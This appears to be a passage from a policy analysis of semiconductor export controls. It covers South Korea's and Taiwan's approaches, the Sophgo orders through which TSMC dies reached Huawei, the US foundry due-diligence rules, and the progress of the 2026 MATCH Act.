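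Allen and Goldston say the US applied its rules to both equipment and HBM because South Korea lacked equivalent controls. That explains the equipment rule better than the HBM rule. An existing rule for advanced computing items covered HBM as soon as Washington added it to the control list, and the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands was for equipment. If South Korea had adopted its own controls on chipmaking equipment, it therefore probably still would not have regained control over decisions about HBM exports.

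Korean memory can still reach China inside American products. SK Hynix needs a US licence to sell HBM directly to a Chinese chip designer, but Nvidia's H20, which Washington approved for sale to China in August 2025, also contains HBM, much of it Korean. Seoul would have commercial grounds to object, although an H20 is a finished processor with known limits, while HBM sold separately could go into a better Chinese one.

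If South Korea wanted to control HBM exports itself, its law might be an obstacle. The August 2024 amendment to its Foreign Trade Act covers items that a group of partner countries controls. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States formed such a group for chipmaking equipment, but the United States imposed the HBM control on its own. South Korea could first try to agree a common HBM control with other governments. Its law on national core technologies is a poor substitute because it mainly covers exports of know-how. That law would be better suited to stopping a company from building an HBM production line in Shanghai than to stopping shipments of finished HBM.

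The companies comply with US rules whether or not Seoul has rules of its own. On November 16, 2026, Washington announced that foundries using American technology would need a licence to supply certain advanced chips to China. By the time the requirement took effect three days later, Samsung had told Chinese customers it was pausing some shipments, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The customers reportedly include Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

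Until then, a Chinese designer could avoid the licence by getting an independent packaging or testing company to confirm that its chip was not covered. The new rule restricts that route and may also delay ordinary smartphone chips. The amount Samsung has held back is unknown, but the speed of its response shows that Washington can stop a Korean shipment without a Korean law, at least when the seller is a large company with a lot to lose in the United States. It is weaker evidence that Washington could do the same with a small firm unknown to American officials.

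### The legal power Seoul has barely used

Since the amendment of August 21, 2024, South Korea's trade ministry has been able to control an item without waiting for the four established international groups. Agreement among a few countries could now be enough.

The change followed two years in which Seoul moved closer to its allies on trade restrictions. It stayed out of the sanctions on Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but joined the allied export controls on Russia in March 2022. In 2023 it signed the Camp David pact with the United States and Japan, which included cooperation on technology and economic security. The government also gave the institute that helps run its export controls a broader role and a new name, the Korea Trade Security Administration.

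Three weeks after the amendment, the trade minister, Inkyo Cheong, said "Economic security requires more than unilateral action". Allen and Goldston take this as a sign of openness to controls outside the traditional groups. It can also be read as a polite complaint about Washington's habit of acting first and asking allies to follow. The amendment fits both readings, because it lets Seoul join a plan that several countries have agreed on but gives it no obvious way to act alone.

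By late 2026 there was still little sign that the ministry had used the new power to match the American equipment controls. In November, Nam (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* that the MATCH Act could pressure South Korea to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which suggests that the country did not yet have equivalent restrictions. After two years, the impeachment of a president no longer explains the delay very well.

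### Why has Seoul held back?

Allen and Goldston attribute South Korea's hesitation to its export-led economy and its fear of Chinese retaliation. The American permissions for Samsung and SK Hynix suggest a third explanation, that South Korea depends too much on American goodwill to set its own policy.

Dependence on trade with China only partly explains South Korea's lack of controls. South Korea's chip exports to Chinese customers were worth $66 billion in 2022, including chips for foreign companies that assemble their products in China. But Japan also depended on Chinese customers, and it still required export licences for more of its chipmaking equipment. South Korea's overall dependence on China was also falling. The United States overtook China as its biggest export market in 2023, and South Korea still didn't introduce controls.

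Korean companies would gain from some controls. China's main memory makers, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND, compete directly with Samsung and SK Hynix and need foreign machines to catch up. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports an argument in South Korea that tighter equipment controls would burden the Korean factories in China but help the companies keep their lead. If the South Korean government cared only about market share, it might want strict controls on YMTC and generous exceptions for the factory in Dalian.

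Fear of Chinese retaliation is more persuasive. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China halted group tours to South Korea and shut most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, which had provided the land. Samsung and SK Hynix can't move their chip factories out of China if it retaliates again. Since April 2026 China has also had a single set of regulations covering its export controls and anti-sanctions measures, which would make a coordinated response easier.

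But Beijing also has reason to keep the Korean factories open, since they bring investment and supply Chinese customers. Part of its approach in late 2026 was to court the companies. After the trouble over Dalian became public, the state-run Global Times accused Washington of "putting its geopolitical objectives ahead of South Korean companies' commercial interests" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). Lee, who favours closer cooperation between Washington and Seoul, thinks the criticism has some basis.

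The American permissions explain less about South Korea's own controls. South Korea amended its law in August 2024, when the factories had open-ended permission and the pressure was relatively low. When Washington replaced that permission with annual licences, Seoul still didn't publicly adopt matching equipment controls. If reliance on the permissions drove Korean policy, one would expect Seoul to adopt controls when its companies most needed Washington's approval. The permissions probably make the companies quick to obey American rules, and they give Seoul a reason to avoid public quarrels with Washington.

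The December 2024 rules give South Korea another, simpler reason not to impose its own controls. American law already restricts Korean HBM and equipment, so a Korean rule would add little and would make Seoul a more obvious target for Beijing. Under the American rules, a company that turns down a Chinese order can blame Washington. The Dutch government disliked having Americans license Dutch machines enough to take back the licensing. South Korea has so far accepted the same treatment, perhaps because it would rather be overruled than be responsible for the restrictions. No official has said this, but it fits the record better than trade dependence alone.

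### What Seoul has said about the 2026 bills

The South Korean government appears to have taken no public position on the MATCH Act or the other export control bills of 2026, but it has consulted its companies. On April 28 the trade ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with chip, AI and quantum technology firms at the export control institute in Seoul. 안 (2026), in *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*, reports that the government wanted to bring the companies' concerns into trade negotiations and changes to its own rules. This suggests that it preferred to deal with American controls through negotiation.

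For Samsung and SK Hynix, the most important part of the MATCH Act is its treatment of foreign-owned factories in China. The bill would restrict Japanese and Dutch machines as well as American ones, which could cut these factories off from the other suppliers that now help them keep up. The draft that Nam describes exempts some equipment exports to existing foreign-owned plants. A broad enough exemption could let Korean companies keep their factories running while YMTC and CXMT struggled to get machines, but a narrow one could leave the plants in Xi'an and Dalian with ageing equipment. Seoul therefore has more reason to lobby quietly over the exemption than to campaign against the bill, as the Dutch trade minister has done.

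## Taiwan: the foundry that makes the chips

The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments can restrict the machines and memory that AI chips depend on. TSMC makes most of the processors, so Taiwan's government could enforce rules about the chips themselves, including how TSMC must build them.

Taiwan is also outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other export control groups, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. It relies on the United States for weapons and for any help it might get against China, which claims the island as its territory. A request from Washington therefore carries more weight in Taipei than in The Hague. Taiwan also has its own reasons to keep advanced chips away from China's armed forces.

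### What Taiwan controls under its own law

Taiwan controls exports of "strategic high-tech commodities" under its Foreign Trade Act of 1993. Allen and Goldston count five lists of these goods. Three apply to particular countries (Russia and Belarus, North Korea, and Iran). The other two cover dual-use and military goods and are based on EU rules. By copying the EU, Taiwan can control the goods that Wassenaar members have agreed to control, although it has no vote in their decisions.

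Taiwan also has a list of "restricted regions", which includes China, but only for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments have avoided naming China, but Taiwan, which has no equipment maker on the scale of ASML or Tokyo Electron, has less to lose by doing so. Taiwan's control did not satisfy the US government, which exempted neither Taiwan nor South Korea from its December 2024 equipment rule.

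In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own entity list. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei almost five years earlier to comply with American rules, so the listing probably changed little for TSMC. It mattered more for smaller suppliers, because Taiwanese officials could now act against them under Taiwanese law.

Older rules limit what Taiwanese chipmakers may build in China and what their engineers may take there. The investment guidelines of 2002 cover foundries, chip design, packaging and testing. In 2022 the government added a list of protected core technologies, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, and people who work on them must pass a strict review before travelling to China. But Taiwan has no controls on services. A research institute funded by the Taiwanese government found in 2024 that the Chinese company Bitmain had designed controlled AI chips with the help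 of Taiwanese engineers working remotely.

Taiwanese officials also want TSMC's plants abroad, including those in the United States, to stay about two generations behind its best process at home. They want this partly to protect jobs and know-how, and partly because they see the newest factories as a source of security.

TSMC's plant in Nanjing needed Taipei's approval for the investment and needs Washington's permission to get American machines and parts. The plant makes chips at 16 nanometres and older processes, far behind TSMC's best, but it needs US permission because the American definition of advanced logic chips starts at 16 nanometres. Washington withdrew the plant's validated end-user status at the end of 2025, as it did for the Korean factories, and gave TSMC an annual licence for 2026. Nanjing brings in only a small share of TSMC's revenue, so this licence gives Washington much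 less leverage over Taiwan than it has over South Korea through the memory factories.

### How Sophgo's orders reached Huawei

In 2019 TSMC was making the Ascend 910A, a first-generation AI processor, for Huawei. A year later the United States applied its foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and TSMC says it has sold the company nothing since September 2020, according to TelecomLead. Huawei's revenue fell by 23 percent between 2019 and 2021.

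Huawei's next processors still contained TSMC silicon because Sophgo, a Chinese design company, ordered it. Sophgo is based in Xiamen and makes AI chips for tasks such as video analysis. heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* explains that Sophgo was an unlikely suspect because the head of Bitmain is said to have co-founded it. Bitmain makes machines for mining cryptocurrency and could hardly do without access to TSMC's factories.

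Sophgo was not on the Entity List, so TSMC could legally make chips for it as long as the chips stayed below the US performance limits and Sophgo was the real customer. In 2023 and 2024, Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products, then passed the chips to Huawei. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), gave this account in a letter to the US Commerce Department.

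In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. The die matched a chip that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC suspended shipments to the company. Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. The match does not show how the dies reached Huawei, but it's hard to think of an innocent way for so many to have ended up there.

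Allen and Goldston also cite a Huawei laptop with a 5-nanometre chip made by TSMC as a sign of TSMC's poor compliance. This is much weaker evidence, because TSMC could legally make such chips for Huawei until September 2020, and Huawei stockpiled them.

### How many chips did Huawei get?

Published estimates of the number of chips range from 2 million to almost 3 million. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts it at more than 2 million. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report, says TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more than 2.9 million dies. The $500 million figure in Moolenaar's letter also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't independently support the firm's die count.

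These figures count dies, not finished processors. An Ascend 910B needs one of these dies and the newer 910C needs two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or about 1.45 million 910Cs.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. That output needs about 2 million dies. If the estimates are right, TSMC's dies could have covered all of it, with around 900,000 left over. SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but it had trouble getting production going. China's leading AI chip therefore probably depended mainly on dies TSMC made in Taiwan during those two years, although TSMC was not supposed to supply them.

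### What a foundry can find out about its customer

TSMC's defence, in effect, is that Sophgo deceived it. The preamble to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote after the affair, gives a good idea of what a foundry can know at each stage of an order:

1. When an order arrives, the foundry knows the customer's name and address and can check them against the Entity List. It can't easily tell who is behind the customer or who will use the chips.
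2. The customer sends a design file. The foundry knows which process the chip needs and how big the die will be. But its contract may forbid it to analyse the file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway.
3. While making the wafers, the foundry can estimate how many transistors each die has.
4. Someone then packages the dies, sometimes joining several together and adding memory. If the foundry does this itself, it knows what the finished product is. If the customer sends the dies to a separate packaging company, the foundry has to rely on what others tell it.
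5. After delivery, the foundry may learn nothing more unless somebody takes a product apart.

The estimate in step 3 is simple:

*transistors on a die ≈ transistors per square millimetre × area of the die*

Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre and a customer orders a die of 300 square millimetres. The die would have about 27 billion transistors. Two such dies in one package would have 54 billion, about as many as Nvidia's A100.

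Under 2023 guidance, a foundry was supposed to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as suspicious. The 27-billion-transistor die would not have met that test on its own. BIS also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance limits, so a customer could stay below the threshold and still get a restricted chip.

But TSMC had some basis for suspicion. A little-known designer of video chips was ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of large dies on an advanced process, and TSMC itself had made Huawei's previous Ascend processor. It could have asked to see the finished product or insisted on packaging the dies, but the rules at the time gave it little reason to do so.

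### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The January 2025 rule put the burden of proof on the seller. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below, BIS presumes that it is a restricted AI chip, and the company needs a licence to send it anywhere in the world. As first written, the rule gave the company three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is one that BIS trusts. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers could qualify if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no Chinese parent company and let the foundry report their details to BIS every quarter.
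- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and certifies that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies, among them Taiwan's ASE, packages the chip and certifies the same thing.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Foundries must also ask less established designers questions, such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

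The rule names Taiwan because Taiwan is in neither of the rule's two groups of allied countries. BIS justified the favourable treatment by saying that these places belong to the control regimes, have the power to control key items or "otherwise have incentive" to comply. Taiwan does not belong to the regimes.

The rule would very probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have qualified as a trusted designer, and a finished Ascend processor would almost certainly exceed 30 billion transistors. If Sophgo had wanted the dies unpackaged, TSMC would have had no certificate and so would have needed a licence. The rule relies on facts a foundry can check, such as the process and the transistor count, while the earlier rules relied largely on the customer's word. It is weaker against a front company that hides its Chinese owners and registers in another country.

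### The gap that opened in May 2025

The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, another regulation of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, which may have made the foundry rule ineffective as well. A foundry would still have to presume that a die was a restricted AI chip, but it could argue that it no longer needed a licence to send such a chip to a designer in Malaysia.

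Members of both parties in Congress complained. Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department in July 2026 that it had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of what made it work. Moolenaar, a Republican, was more cautious in August, calling the position ambiguous. He said that TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule as far as his committee knew, but he still worried about another failure like the Sophgo case.

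Neither letter identified a chip that had got through the gap. The gap was also narrower than the comparison with Sophgo suggests. Sophgo was openly Chinese, and restricted AI chips for Chinese companies still needed a licence. The danger was a front company in a third country with hidden Chinese owners.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 16, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It keeps the presumption about advanced chips but removes some of the ways to overcome it for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change does not affect approved and authorised designers.

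Certification by an approved packaging company seems to be the route most affected. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that foundries had used it as a fast track for designers in third countries, and that Washington feared Chinese companies were using it through shell companies. TSMC and Samsung then paused some shipments of advanced chips to China. But BIS also dropped the worldwide licence requirement, so a well-disguised front company in a country not covered by the new rules may still be able to order chips without a licence.

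### A possible fine of $1 billion

The United States put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025 but has taken much longer to decide what to do about TSMC. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. According to Taiwan News, US law allows penalties of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, which would be $1 billion for Sophgo's $500 million of orders.

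Taiwan's economy minister said at the time that there had been no official notice of a fine. Sixteen months later, in August 2026, Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential.

The US government has reasons to go slowly. A company can be liable under US export law even if a customer deceived it, but a large fine is harder to justify when the government gave foundries so little guidance. TSMC had also just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and trade talks with Taiwan were under way. No official has linked the investment to the investigation, so any connection is a guess.

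Taiwan's government appears to have taken no action against TSMC. It is unclear whether it could have, since the restriction on supplying Huawei was American and Huawei was not yet on Taiwan's list. Taiwan added Huawei eight months after the teardown, but an earlier listing would not have stopped the orders, because they were in Sophgo's name.

### Taipei starts to act on chip smuggling

Until 2026, Taiwan relied almost entirely on American law to control AI chips. Exporting them to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China*. When the authorities made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in May 2026, they had to use charges of falsifying documents. Prosecutors can do little with such charges against smugglers whose paperwork is accurate.

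The United States was much further along in prosecuting smuggling. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations by November 2026, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Taiwan was negotiating its own export controls in trade talks with Washington. According to The Edge Singapore, Taiwan had broadly agreed to follow the American approach and was likely to restrict sales to China of AI chips above a certain processing power, but it had not decided how far to go. The rules would also give Taiwanese regulators more power over servers containing Nvidia chips, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026). That matters because Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn assemble many of the world's AI servers, so smugglers can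 buy chips in Taiwan long after they leave TSMC's factory.

Deputy economy minister Ho Chin-tsang did not confirm the plan. Ho said the government would keep talking to Washington about illegal transshipment and spoke of "mutual export control goals", according to *Taiwan to Tighten Chip Exports to China?* (Lai, 2026). A Dutch minister would be unlikely to describe American demands that way.

Such a law would mostly ban sales that American law already restricts, so Taiwanese companies would give up little legal business. It could still help enforcement, since Taiwanese officers can inspect a warehouse in Taoyuan without asking another government.

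### Does moving factories weaken the silicon shield?

Taiwanese leaders have long argued that chips help protect the island. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called the industry a "silicon shield". TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was more tentative a year later, saying that because the company supplies so much of the world, "maybe somebody will refrain from attacking".

China might hold back from attacking Taiwan because a war would cut off chips that its own industry needs, or because it expects the United States and others to defend Taiwan to protect their own chip supply.

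American policy weakens both. If Chinese companies can't legally buy TSMC's best chips, China has less to lose from a war that stops production, though its phone makers and carmakers would still need the less advanced ones. The United States also has less to lose if TSMC makes more of its best chips in Arizona. Dependence on Taiwan gives Washington a reason to reduce it, which tends to weaken the shield.

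The idea has never been tested, and it's easy to overrate. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and its leaders might accept severe economic damage to enforce that claim. American help would also depend on much more than chips. But Taiwan's government can want to keep the shield without being sure that it works.

In 2025, the United States demanded that half of the chips it needs be made domestically. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered that "we will not agree to such a condition", according to Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025).

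The United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, Taiwan Clinch Deal to Cut Tariffs, Boost Chip Investment* (2026), it lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, the same as for Japan and South Korea, and Taiwanese chip companies were to increase financing for their American operations by $500 billion. About half of that was direct investment and the rest was credit guarantees. The fuller agreement they signed in February noted the investment promise but added no specific commitments on chips.

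The US Commerce Department said the January deal would bring about a "massive reshoring" of the chip industry. Cheng called it an extension of Taiwan's industry, "not an industrial relocation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told reporters that on current plans Taiwan would remain the world's most important producer of AI chips, according to Firstpost.

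Kung will probably be right for several years, since new factories take a long time to build and TSMC introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. But the United States has kept up its pressure. In September 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington was planning a broad tariff on chips that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

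Taiwan's government has bargained hard over where TSMC builds its factories, and much less over who may buy the chips. Taiwan loses little by giving up Chinese customers for AI chips, because US law had already barred sales to most of them and the chips might strengthen the army that threatens Taiwan. If the factories moved abroad, Taiwan could lose jobs, tax revenue and perhaps some protection from China. Its cooperation on exports to China is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a US rule that made TSMC's chips less attractive to customers outside China.

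## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allies

Since 2022 Washington has usually tightened its own rules on chipmaking equipment first and then waited for the Netherlands and Japan to follow. When it claimed authority over foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries, even though their controls were still looser than its own. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would put a time limit on that arrangement, which ChinaTalk interprets as a decision by Congress to end the allies' grace period. Allies would have a fixed number of days to adopt controls with the same effect as the American ones. The United States would then apply its own controls to companies from any country that had not done so.

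Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on April 2, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version eleven days later. As of December 5, the MATCH Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

### How the deadline works

The steps are much the same in every version, though the number of days varies. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), they would run as follows:

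1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment that China and a few other countries can't yet make well enough or in large enough volumes. They also list the Chinese factories that matter most for advanced chips.
2. Meanwhile American diplomats ask each ally that makes such equipment to stop selling it anywhere in China. They also ask it to deny the listed factories almost any equipment, and any servicing.
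3. Within 150 days, Commerce applies the same restrictions to American companies, where it hasn't already.
4. By the same date, officials certify to Congress that each ally has matched the controls, or that diplomacy has failed and more delay would harm American security.
5. Where diplomacy has failed, Commerce claims jurisdiction over that ally's equipment and imposes the controls itself.
6. Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls.
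7. If the ally complies later, Commerce may lift the American controls. If the ally then weakens its rules, Commerce must restore them within 60 days.

The last step favours Washington, because an ally that complies late has no guarantee of getting its licensing power back. The version that a House committee approved in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), goes further by counting "licensing administration policies or practices" as a way of weakening a control. Dutch officials could have the required rules and still lose their power over ASML's exports if they approved too many Chinese orders.

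All versions of the bill give allies some choice in how they comply. An ally can use other policies that have "the same practical effect", so the Netherlands could keep its country-neutral law and refuse licence applications for exports to China without naming China in a regulation. In June, Baumgartner added another concession in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would let officials certify an ally's compliance to Congress in confidence. That would suit the Netherlands and Japan, which never published their January 2023 agreement with the United States.

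The House and Senate texts also differ on what triggers the American controls. Under the House texts, Commerce must extend its controls unless officials can certify that every allied supplier has complied. Under the Senate text, it must do so only for a country where officials have certified that diplomacy failed. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with The Hague could delay that certification. It would miss a legal deadline, but no controls would follow automatically.

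### Is 150 days enough?

The Dutch and Japanese governments have never moved that fast. Japan's first equipment controls took effect 289 days after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch ones after 329 days. Even counted from the January 2023 agreement, the controls took 177 and 217 days. Starting from that agreement, both governments would have missed a 150-day deadline but met the 240-day one in the House committee's text.

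They could probably move faster this time because they would be extending existing lists. But the bill also calls for a presumption of denial, which neither government has publicly adopted, and for restrictions on named factories, which Dutch law has no ordinary way to impose.

Chinese factories would have those months to stock up, as they did in 2023. The bill requires officials to explain what they are doing about stockpiling only if they use the waiver.

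### Which machines and factories it covers

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Dutch government leaves some older machines uncontrolled based on their overlay, but the bill would make that test irrelevant for sales to China.

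The bill uses two methods to reach machines built in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. One is to claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine that contains any controlled American content or a chip presumably made using American technology, which covers practically every modern machine. The December 2024 rule made a similar claim, and the House committee's text explicitly lets Commerce remove the exemptions that allies received.

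The other method is to restrict essential components that are already under American jurisdiction. ASML gets its DUV light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. Commerce could forbid their use in machines bound for China. This would be much easier to enforce than a claim of jurisdiction over the finished machine, because the light source has to leave the United States first. Commerce would also write directly to the heads of the foreign companies, setting out their legal obligations and the penalties.

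An "allied supplier country" is any friendly country that makes the listed equipment, including components. Germany would very probably qualify, since its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. South Korea might qualify too, if any of its toolmakers' products are on the list.

The listed factories would include advanced-node plants in China, as well as plants run by SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC that Washington already restricts. The list would also include Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. This would close two of the gaps Kevin Wolf described to the Senate in 2023, concerning named buyers and Chinese toolmakers.

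The bill would exempt foreign-owned factories in China from the new controls if they exist when it becomes law and remain foreign-owned. The exemption would cover Samsung's factory in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Dalian and Wuxi, and TSMC's in Nanjing. They would still need the annual licences that Washington already requires for American equipment. A new Korean factory in China would not be exempt, and the Dalian plant would lose its exemption if SK Hynix sold it to a Chinese company.

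### What changed between April and December

| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House committee, April 22 | Defence bill, as reported December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Sales to listed factories | Allies must deny licences | Allies must deny licences | Allies must presume denial | Not reported |
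| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear default | US permission needed, but no outright ban |
| Equipment named for country-wide controls | Immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and others | The same | Immersion DUV, by reference to the US control list | Not reported in detail |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | Not reported |

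The bill's sponsors scaled it back within two weeks of introducing it. Freifeld, who saw the revised text for Reuters, reported on April 16 that it kept the country-wide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. But it dropped the country-wide curbs on cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures and are made by Tokyo Electron and the American company Lam Research. According to TrendForce, the revision also removed the automatic denial of applications to service equipment, which had troubled foreign companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version 36 to 8.

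Once the waiver is counted, the committee's version adds only 60 days to the original bill, raising the maximum from 240 days to 300.

Press reports that give allies 150 days are describing either the original bills or the version in the defence package. The defence package version seems to combine the Senate's deadline with the House committee's softer treatment of servicing. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since it comes from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a small technology news site that draws partly on Bloomberg. But it fits an earlier statement by American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the MATCH Act, that the Senate's defence bill would contain "a stronger version" than the House committee's.

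### Where the bill stands on December 5, 2026

The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy and authorises spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so legislators like to attach bills to it that might not get a vote on their own. On June 16 Baumgartner filed his revised text as an amendment to the House's defence bill. The next day a coalition organised by FDD Action asked congressional leaders to add five export control measures to the NDAA (*Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

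The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The bill probably did not include the MATCH Act, because American Compass and two other groups later wrote to House leaders asking them to add the Act to the final version. The Senate was the more promising route. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said in mid-July that senators planned to include the Act in a package of agreed amendments, along with two bills on AI chips. Senate Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill, but their objections were to the Iran war and the cost.

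Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, removing the last obstacle among the committee chairs, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the final legislator whose approval was needed. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the combined defence bill, which both chambers must then pass and the president must sign.

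The MATCH Act could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip measure removed from the defence bill. The administration had taken no public position on the MATCH Act by mid-July. If the president signs it in December with a 150-day limit, the deadline will fall in May 2027.

### Why supporters want it

The main argument for the MATCH Act is that American companies face restrictions that their foreign competitors don't. An American engineer needs a US licence to maintain a machine in a Chinese factory making advanced-node chips, while ASML's staff in China can do some of the same work without one. The sponsors' announcement, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* (Senate Democrats), says the bill would apply controls uniformly to American and allied companies. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool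 Sales to China* (2026) describes a similar aim and identifies ASML and Tokyo Electron as the main targets.

*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that Washington should rally its partners for security reasons too, because China's military ambitions depend on this equipment. If a Chinese factory can replace an American machine with a Japanese one, the American control costs an American company a sale and has little effect on the factory.

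The facts behind both arguments are mostly sound. House investigators found that ASML and Tokyo Electron had increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules for American ones. But equal treatment and security are different goals, and the House committee's text openly protects equal treatment by forbidding any use of the waiver that would harm the "technology leadership" of American companies compared with allied ones. The gap in the controls is still real, but that clause will not reassure allied officials, who already suspected commercial motives in 2023.

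### Objections and replies

The Dutch object on grounds of sovereignty, because an American law would decide which Dutch-made machines a Dutch company may sell. Supporters can reply that the bill requires diplomacy first and lets each ally keep its own licensing system. That reply is only partly convincing, because Washington would judge whether an ally's licensing decisions were strict enough, and the ally could lose the power to approve sales.

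Beijing might punish the allies for complying. In July, China's government denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). It also has better tools for retaliating than it did in 2023. Its April 2026 regulations bring together export controls and anti-sanctions measures, making it easier for officials to both cut off supplies and act against a company. Under a 2021 law, Chinese companies can already sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against them. ASML could therefore face American penalties if it services a machine and a Chinese lawsuit if it refuses.

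However, an ally that acts because American law forces it to can tell Beijing that it had no choice. This may be one reason Seoul has tolerated American control over Korean memory exports. But Chinese officials might not accept the excuse, and a government that quietly tightened its own rules to meet the deadline could not use it.

Another concern is that the bill could prolong the 2026 memory shortage by restricting equipment for CXMT and YMTC, which might otherwise help relieve it. The exemption for foreign-owned factories largely addresses this concern, because Samsung and SK Hynix could keep producing in China. NAND prices had also started to fall by November. The concern is stronger for DRAM, where CXMT is the Chinese challenger.

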